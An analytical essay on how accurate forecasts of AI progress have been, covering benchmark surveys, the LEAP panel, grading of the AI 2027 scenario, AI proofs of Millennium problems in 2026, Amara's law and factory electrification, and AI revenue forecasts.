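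Two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules are hard to beat on such questions. But a forecast of no change would have been far off for MATH. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

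The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, by checking whether the people who were right about 2024 agreed about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. There were only 38 of these questions, most of them not about AI, so a weak correlation could have gone undetected, but the results so far don't show that better forecasters favour either side of the debate about long-term risk.

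### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 were the first large set to be about right. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media around the end of 2024. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience of AI, but usually no more than five years. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the researchers' combined forecast.

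In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model far better at mathematics and programming, so the table gives two starting scores where they differ.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research, with 1 as the level of human experts | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
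| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was somewhat high. The OSWorld forecast is harder to judge, because Epoch AI called it fairly close when the result stood at 66.3% and then corrected the result to 72.6%. The Cybench forecast was clearly wrong. Some forecasters had thought the tasks looked hard and hadn't extrapolated from existing scores. Others had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, for fear that people would see their models as hacking tools. Even someone who understood the technology perfectly could have made this second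 mistake, because it was about what companies would publish.

The pooled forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was excellent, but it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. People who answered before o3 had a median about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% too high. The later group may also have started from too high a baseline, because OpenAI's own test gave o3 a score of about 24%, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the answer, never measured it above 18.7%. RE-Bench has a similar but smaller problem, since the final score covers only five of its seven tasks and the strongest models of December 2025 hadn't been tested on it.

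About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, and highest on SWE-bench, at 87%, and averaged about 81% across the five benchmarks. These participants appear well calibrated, but five questions about one year of AI progress are too few to establish that, and people who gave ranges may have been more careful than the rest.

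Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, with a tiny difference in favour of the later group. This makes sense because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, if they don't believe the benchmarks measure what matters. Predicting next year's scores correctly doesn't settle that disagreement. Similarly, accurate short-term forecasts in the 2022 tournament didn't settle disagreements about long-term risks.

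### LEAP

Most of these exercises polled a new group of people each time. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has instead put monthly questions to the same group of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Sarma and colleagues think this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

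No benchmark can settle some questions, so the panel itself decides the outcome. Artificial general intelligence, for example, will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. This method is workable, but it requires forecasters to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology, and it can make the answers hard to report. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, and a reader objected that the answers didn't support that summary.

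The LEAP panel's early forecasts of benchmark scores have been poor. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

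In one sense, the five-year forecast was off by about five years. But as a reader of the report pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, and the best models had each solved one. The experts in effect expected the best model to solve two problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had together solved three different problems, so what AI could do improved less than the best score did. The experts still expected far too little, but such a short test exaggerates the size of their error.

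Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. This time the horizon was measured at a success rate of 80%, which gives much shorter times than the usual 50%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected over eight months.

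The 80% horizon has almost certainly passed all three forecasts since. If it grew from May at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, it would have reached roughly ten hours by then, three times the experts' forecast. The median expert had also given even odds that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. By the same rough calculation, models reached that level in 2026.

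The measurements are imprecise enough to matter here. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. If that applies at the 80% level too, the May figure should have been about four hours, and the panel's forecasts for December were already out of date when it made them. Human times for the longest tasks are even less certain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version in use that spring, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest relied on estimates.

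Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and later joined METR, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was just under five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a bit in case progress was speeding up. In March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

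Her forecast was still good. She had put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours, roughly where the horizon stood in November. At the latest rate of growth, the horizon goes from 24 hours to 40 in less than three months. She had also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026, and November's record of 174 was only about four months of progress above that.

### AI 2027

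In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It became the best-known forecast of very fast progress. It includes many numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026 that the group could check, and most were too high.

The group grades the scenario by its pace. For each quantity, the question is how far along the scenario's path the real world has got:

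pace = time the scenario needed to reach today's level ÷ time the real world needed

If the scenario reached some level after eight months and the real world took twelve, the pace is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) arrived in February at an overall pace of about 65%. One can use the pace to move any date in the scenario:

new date = starting date + (scenario's date − starting date) ÷ pace

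If progress continues at 0.65 times the scenario's speed, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, at the end of 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would happen after 51 months, in the middle of 2029. The delay therefore grows steadily with the forecast horizon.

The single figure of 65% depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The forecasters thought this gave computing too much weight, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%. This seems reasonable, and it's to their credit that they chose the method that made them look worse, whereas Kurzweil chose one that made him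 look better when he graded his own predictions.

Some of the individual grades are odder. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the expected one. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 104% of the pace predicted by the group's model, but 66% of the pace shown by a curve that the group had drawn wrongly on the published graph. The scenario also did badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, the baseline from which progress was measured.

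When the group repeated the exercise in August 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. Progress may have sped up since the earlier estimate, but the group had also dropped some predictions that were past their date, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. The new figure can't be compared with the earlier one unless both are calculated from the same list of predictions.

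The scenario's forecast for time horizons still looked too fast near the end of 2026. At its pace, models would have been completing tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80% success, by the end of the year. In November they could complete tasks of about one week, with 50% success.

*AI 2027* is a single story, though, so de Blanc's warning about single pictures of the future applies to it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had given even odds that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2030, while the scenario had this happening in March 2027. Progress at 100% of the scenario's pace would have astonished him. The AI Futures Project's staff were also good at forecasting a single year. Their *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of them came 10th and 16th of 413 in the AI Digest survey, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, came 41st.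 They beat most people on Cybench, where the crowd's forecast was too low, and did worst on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where their own forecasts were too high.

At 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. That error of four months per year is modest, and far smaller than the three-year error in the 2021 crowd forecast for MATH. A reader who took *AI 2027* literally in spring 2025 would have had a better idea of late 2026 than one who trusted the typical AI researcher.

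### Learning or selection

The AI Digest's median forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the actual results than Hypermind's for 2022. This may not mean that forecasters learned, because the two groups were mostly different people. Hypermind's were general forecasters competing for small prizes, while the AI Digest's already followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it.

Forecasters in general do not seem to have improved. The LEAP experts had seen everything the AI Digest group had, plus another year of developments, and their forecasts were still far too low on programming problems in December 2025 and on time horizons the following spring. The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated scores on MATH even though they already knew about Minerva. Who makes a forecast seems to matter more than when they make it. Optimism about AI can't be the whole explanation, since the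 AI Digest participants who expected human-level AI later did just as well as the rest. Knowing the benchmarks and following each new model may matter more.

The questions for 2025 were also easier in one respect. MATH started at 6.9% and had a long way to rise. After o3, SWE-bench started at 71.7%, so anyone who forecast a rise could miss by 28 points at most. A fairer comparison uses the share of the actual gain that forecasters expected:

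| Benchmark | Gain expected | Actual gain | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 to 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 13% |
| MMLU, 2021 to 2022 | 13 points | 23.5 points | 56% |
| Cybench, 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |

On this measure, the miss on Cybench was about as bad as the earlier one on MMLU. Forecasts did better in 2025 because no miss was as bad as the one on MATH, and because the median forecast was close or too high on three benchmarks. The MATH miss came from a sudden jump on a single day, so the lack of a similar miss in 2025 is partly luck.

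Some individuals probably did learn. Steinhardt was surprised by the 2021 forecasts, thought hard about why, and was well calibrated a year later, though on only two questions. He had also believed that experts were worse forecasters than the Hypermind crowd, but changed his mind when the tournament's experts did better. He explained that he had been comparing the crowd with experts' casual remarks, and that experts take more care when they have to write down a number with a little money at stake. He added that selection might also have played a part, since experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to have a good one.

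LEAP has begun to supply the missing evidence on how the same people's forecasts change over time. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. On average, the experts raised their forecasts by 0.2 points and the superforecasters by 0.4. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer. Because the forecasts are for 2040, it is too early to tell whether the changes made them more accurate.

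AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, with questions that resolve at the end of the year. Anyone who took part in both rounds will then have two graded sets of forecasts, which would allow a comparison of their accuracy before and after they saw their first results.

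## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026 as a test of expectations

AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well, but others at the time badly misjudged how soon AI would solve famous mathematical problems. Most of the forecasts about mathematics concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In the autumn of 2026 an AI system solved a second, and a mathematician working with another AI system solved a third.

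People discuss this case because it surprised them, so it can't show how often forecasts fail this badly. But several groups had written down dates and probabilities only a year or so before the results, so anyone can measure how far off they were.

### What forecasters expected

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

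Experts with low forecasts often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought a solution would need new concepts, and doubted that existing kinds of AI could invent them. Experts with high forecasts cited AI's gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within 12 to 18 months.

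Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP paper, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He based the 2% on Clay's rules, under which a solution is accepted only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. Someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 for it to count by the end of 2027.

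For the later dates, Mayland relied most on Hassabis's remark, after considering whether it was hype. He also kept in mind Moravec's observation that tasks people find very hard can be fairly easy for machines. He concluded that he was more likely underestimating progress than overestimating it.

Metaculus had several similar questions. The strictest, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033. By July 2025 it was July 2036, and later it was December 2035. It is odd that the date moved later while AI was improving quickly, but only 14 to 17 people had answered, so one or two new forecasters could have moved it.

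In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. The date of the solution was a bigger surprise than AI solving it before people did.

### What happened

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can break down, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the equations stop giving finite answers. OpenAI also translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

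The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. It began with about 100 copies of the model and went up to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI.

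The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. Leaving out some smaller factors:

largest error in the estimate ≈ x^θ, with θ = 1/2

For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating that count is at most around a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version in which θ can be any fixed number below 1. Nobody had proved even this version until October 2026.

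On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker version, along with several hundred other results. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it mostly connected old ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked with the company's AI system, Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent checking programs had confirmed it by the next day (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with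 another of OpenAI's results from 6 October and ends less than six weeks later (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Comparing like with like

Measured from the announcements, every one of these forecasts was years too late.

| Question | Asked | Forecasters | Median date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium problem (LEAP experts) | Aug–Sept 2025 | 277 | About mid-2038 | 12 years early |
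| AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | July 2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 10 years early |
| Anyone solves the next one | Nov 2025 | 61 | Sept 2031 | 5 years early |
| Anyone resolves the Riemann hypothesis | July 2025 | 65 | April 2044 | 17 years early |
| Riemann hypothesis, in a question about all six problems | Nov 2025 | 21 | Dec 2059 | 33 years early |

The LEAP date is a rough one, from drawing a straight line between the experts' 20% for 2030 and their 60% for 2040.

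The 33-year gap deserves little weight. Three times as many people made the April 2044 forecast, listed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), only four months earlier, and the two dates are more than fifteen years apart. The larger group was also very unsure and gave a one-in-four chance of an answer before June 2030, so a proof in 2026 was early but not unthinkable.

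Some forecasts were also out of date. Just before Alpöge's announcement, the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035, about nine years too late. Mowshowitz calls it slightly unfair to treat this as a forecast made that week, because many users don't keep updating their numbers. He assumes a fresh forecast would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

The two proofs may not count under the strict Metaculus question. Alpöge guided Claude, so the Riemann proof probably fails the requirement that the AI work independently. The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to qualify, although OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had also spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work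 before its public release. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, so a strict judge might hesitate to count this proof too. If it does qualify and a journal publishes it in 2028, the gap on this question shrinks from ten years to about eight.

LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if Clay reports that someone has found a solution and a panel of five mathematicians agrees that any AI assistance was original, important and probably indispensable. If Clay has to apply its two-year rule first, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI solved a Millennium problem a year after the survey. Mayland's 2% forecast will then score better than a 50% forecast from someone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the rule.

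Many of the experts must have overlooked the rule or read the question differently, since applying it would have put their median for 2027 near zero. Fortunately, their forecast of the mathematics comes out about the same on either reading. If someone gives a probability p to a solution within n years, and the chance is the same each year, then:

chance in the first year = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Experts who ignored the rule gave a 10% chance of a solution within about 2.3 years, which implies 4.5% for the first year if the chance is the same each year. Under the rule, a problem had to be solved by the end of 2028 to count in 2030, so the experts' 20% covers about 3.3 years and implies 6.5% for the first. Mayland's 40% implies about 14%. Their actual first-year estimates were probably lower, because anyone who expects AI to improve will give later years a higher chance. The median expert gave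 what happened a chance of roughly one in twenty, and Mayland gave it about one in seven.

The two-year rule reduces LEAP's gap from twelve years to about ten. Realistic allowances therefore remove about a sixth of the gap on LEAP's question and a fifth on the strict Metaculus one. Clay took more than seven years to accept the Poincaré proof, and another wait that long would reduce LEAP's gap to four or five years. The forecast that someone would solve the next problem in 2031, with or without AI, was still five years too late.

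Forecasters had been right not to expect an immediate solution. In January 2025, 75 people answering the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance of success before July, and no AI succeeded. By the second half of 2026, superforecasters had also raised their estimates a good deal. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that they gave a 10% chance of one more solution before the end of the year. That is a much higher rate than 5% for a whole year, and a single success is not strong evidence against it.

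### Why the forecasts were too slow

One explanation is that forecasters judged the problems by how hard people had found them. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have started from one solution in the prize's 25 years and assumed the same average rate in future:

chance of at least one solution = 1 − e^(−years ÷ 25)

| By the end of | Past rate alone | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
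| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The match for 2027 and 2030 is very close. It may be a coincidence, since the experts gave many different reasons and a median blends them. Even so, people who thought AI would make hardly any difference before 2030 would be expected to give figures like these. Mayland considered one solution in 25 years too generous a starting point, because most of the problems are far older than the prize. He still gave twice the median for 2030, mainly because he took Hassabis seriously.

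Past rates of progress are a good guide when the same kind of people keep working in the same way, but a poor guide to what a new kind of solver will find hard. In March 2026 the leading mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Experts who doubted that AI could invent concepts were mostly thinking of the first route. The quasi-Riemann proof used the second, which probably suits a system trained on far more mathematics than any specialist has read. It is less clear whether the full proof did too, because mathematicians have only begun to read it.

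Another explanation is that computers can check proofs, so companies can train models by trial and reward without paying mathematicians to grade millions of attempts. Computer checking also speeds up acceptance, because mathematicians usually need months to verify an important proof and could not have read 17 million lines in a day.

The checker may have mattered less during the search. OpenAI's Lean verification took another 17 hours after the 88 hours of work on Navier–Stokes, so the agents seem to have found the argument first and formalised it later.

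Checkability is a good explanation for why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in most other work, but a weaker one for the forecasting error, because forecasters already knew about it. Many of LEAP's more optimistic experts mentioned it in 2025. A sceptic on the panel had also considered it, but thought that training a model to surpass the best mathematicians might be a different kind of problem from training it to match them. This doubt was reasonable and still unresolved at the time.

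OpenAI's effort was also far greater than forecasters seem to have imagined. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's, and fewer agents were running at the start, but no university could put that much labour into one problem in half a week. The computing cost millions of dollars, more than the prize, which OpenAI said it would not claim. LEAP's summary of the experts' reasons covers benchmarks, past rates and the limits of current AI, but not how much a company might spend on a single problem.

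Spending can't be the whole explanation either. Brown knew what resources OpenAI had and still didn't expect a solution. The model had been in training only since late August, so even the people who built it had little idea what it could do.

After the Riemann proof, some people suggested that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. There is a little independent support for this from the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been writing a different proof of more than 900 pages without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. He says it is far from ready. If it works, the problem was also within human reach in 2026, and less of the surprise is due to AI.

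### Who saw it coming

Hassabis came closest on the date. His forecast, a year and a half from January 2025, was for July 2026, and that September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, which the press had identified as the problem he meant. He was wrong only about which company would solve it. The result was also well within the expectations of a quarter of LEAP's experts, who had given at least even odds for 2030.

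The claims about the Riemann hypothesis described what an AI proof would mean, but gave no date for one. According to Yudkowsky, people had named the hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it. Like a high shock level, such views are compatible with a proof in 2026 or in 2060. The people who held them may deserve credit for picking the right warning sign, but the views can't count as forecasts that came true.

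Hardly anyone seems to have published a forecast of a Riemann proof in 2026. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof appeared. A small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no proof at 75% at one point and 86% at another, though it counted only a proof published in a prestigious journal. Claude did no better than people when asked about a proof within 40 days, giving a chance of 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its worst mistake was to overlook that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

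Anyone who followed mathematicians' opinions closely had some warning, because at least one sceptic had changed his mind before the autumn. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in 2025 that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

After the proof, some forecasters probably overcorrected. Within about a week, the odds on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Traders also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days, which he considers too high. OpenAI's model had worked on P versus NP and the other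 open problems in September, but the company announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes.

### Whether the surprise carries over to other work

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. The mathematician Häggström agrees, and points out that software and cybersecurity, the other fields in which AI advanced most over the past year, also have much in common with AI research. Some people say the Riemann hypothesis was merely easier than expected. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, replied that radically more efficient ways of building AI might be too.

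Williams takes just as seriously the opposite possibility, that a model's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the model could still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

AI research is harder to score than a proof but easier to score than a wedding. Researchers can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but the test may need a large and expensive training run, while checking a proof takes hours. Someone also has to decide what is worth testing. Riemann and the Clay Institute had stated their problems exactly, so the AI systems only had to find answers. When models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, which suggests that models are much weaker at coming up with good questions than at answering them.

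Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why something is true and to supply ideas they can use elsewhere, and these qualities are hard to check. The Lean community confirmed Alpöge's proof in a day, but Williams expects mathematicians to spend months looking for its insights, and the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet how many there are. The surprise is therefore a strong reason to expect sudden progress where someone can state the goal exactly and check the result easily, but a much weaker one where people have to argue about whether the work is any good.

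## Forecasts of AI's use and economic effects

A forecast of AI's economic effects has to predict whether the technology will work, how many people will use it, and how much their output will change. A technology can work and still have no customers, or have customers who produce no more than before. The spread of a working technology into use, called diffusion, can take decades.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of new technology, describes how VideaHealth sold dentists software that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists didn't mind help with finding cavities, but they were much keener on coloured overlays that they could show to patients, many of whom hear the diagnosis and never come back for the filling. A test of the software's accuracy would not have predicted that dentists would prefer the overlays.

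### Amara's law

The best-known rule about such effects is Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. According to the law, people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

Amara may not have been the first to state the law named after him. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but also quotes a 1965 book in which the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider called a very similar sentence "a modern maxim". Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara, thought the first version was probably in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. In a note that Ridley reprints in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Saffo adds that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s.

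The versions of the maxim differ on how long the short run is. According to Licklider's, people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. In Bill Gates's 1996 wording, the periods are two years and ten (WIST, 2023). Ridley thinks people expect too much of the first ten years, too little of the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. A ten-year forecast should therefore be too low according to Licklider and Gates, and too high according to Ridley. Unless someone specifies the periods beforehand, almost any history will fit the maxim.

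With the dates fixed, two results would count against the law: short-run forecasts that were mostly too low, or long-run forecasts that were mostly too high. Some older forecasts already seem to count against it. Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000, a long-run forecast made 33 years ahead, overestimated progress outside computing. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 mobile phones, made twenty years ahead, was far too low, which fits the law. But people usually apply the law to technologies that eventually succeeded, such as electricity and the internet, and leave out failures such as human hibernation. This makes the second half of the law look more reliable than it is.

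Digitopoly explains the law by arguing that both errors come from looking at the technology instead of the economy around it. At first, people overlook the purchasing rules, the training and the staff who like their old routines. Later, they overlook how much thousands of firms can achieve by trying things and copying one another. For example, compressed music files worked well in the 1990s, but a legal music business needed licences and ways to pay, and it took about two decades to arrive at streaming. This explanation is plausible, but it can't show how often the errors happen.

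### The slow electrification of factories

Economists often illustrate slow diffusion with the electric factory. In 1990, when firms had been buying computers for years without much growth in productivity, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. The first central power stations opened in 1881. By 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam still supplied about 80%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

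The motors were good enough well before that, but factory buildings didn't suit them. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. Builders stacked the floors and packed the machines around the shafts. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement, using each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines, which saved little.

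The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines in the order the work passed through them. Managers could rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that machines ran only when someone needed them, and that workers, rather than the steam engine, could set the pace.

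*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation that factory owners were slow to adopt electricity largely because it didn't pay to replace steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. Electricity from large regional stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the 1920s, firms had the money and confidence to build new factories.

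The effect on output came late and was very large. Productivity in American manufacturing, meaning output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, with growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Half-converted factories had lowered the earlier figures, because their owners had paid for motors while keeping the old shafts and engines, and so had more capital for much the same output.

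Electricity was only one of the causes. David's calculations tie about half of the acceleration to the new motors. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe had ended and hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave firms a strong reason to use their workers better. British factories later caught up with American ones in using electricity, but productivity growth there rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year.

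This history explains how a technology can work for forty years before it shows up in the statistics. It is weaker evidence for Amara's law, because the law is about forecasts, and a delay doesn't show that anyone expected faster results. Engineers saw the potential clearly by 1900, according to the summary of David's paper. Testing the law would require finding out what people in 1890 expected by 1900 and by 1930.

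David and Wright also warned against using the electrification of factories to predict when computers would raise productivity. That history showed it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow. Firms can start using AI more easily than electric motors because they can run it on computers they already own. But a factory eventually wears out and has to be replaced, while a firm's records and procedures don't, so the firm can go on fitting AI into the old ones indefinitely.

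### Revenue

Participants in AI Digest's survey forecast most of the 2025 benchmark scores fairly well but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Part of the error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The two parts of the error multiply:

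outcome ÷ forecast = (true start ÷ stated start) × (actual growth ÷ expected growth)

The forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion, which made it too low by a factor of about 1.36. It also implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, to $16 billion, while revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, a further factor of 1.4. Multiplied together, the two factors give 1.9, so each explains about half of the miss. Epoch AI also considered whether participants had confused the annualized rate with the year's total revenue, but only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts clearly had.

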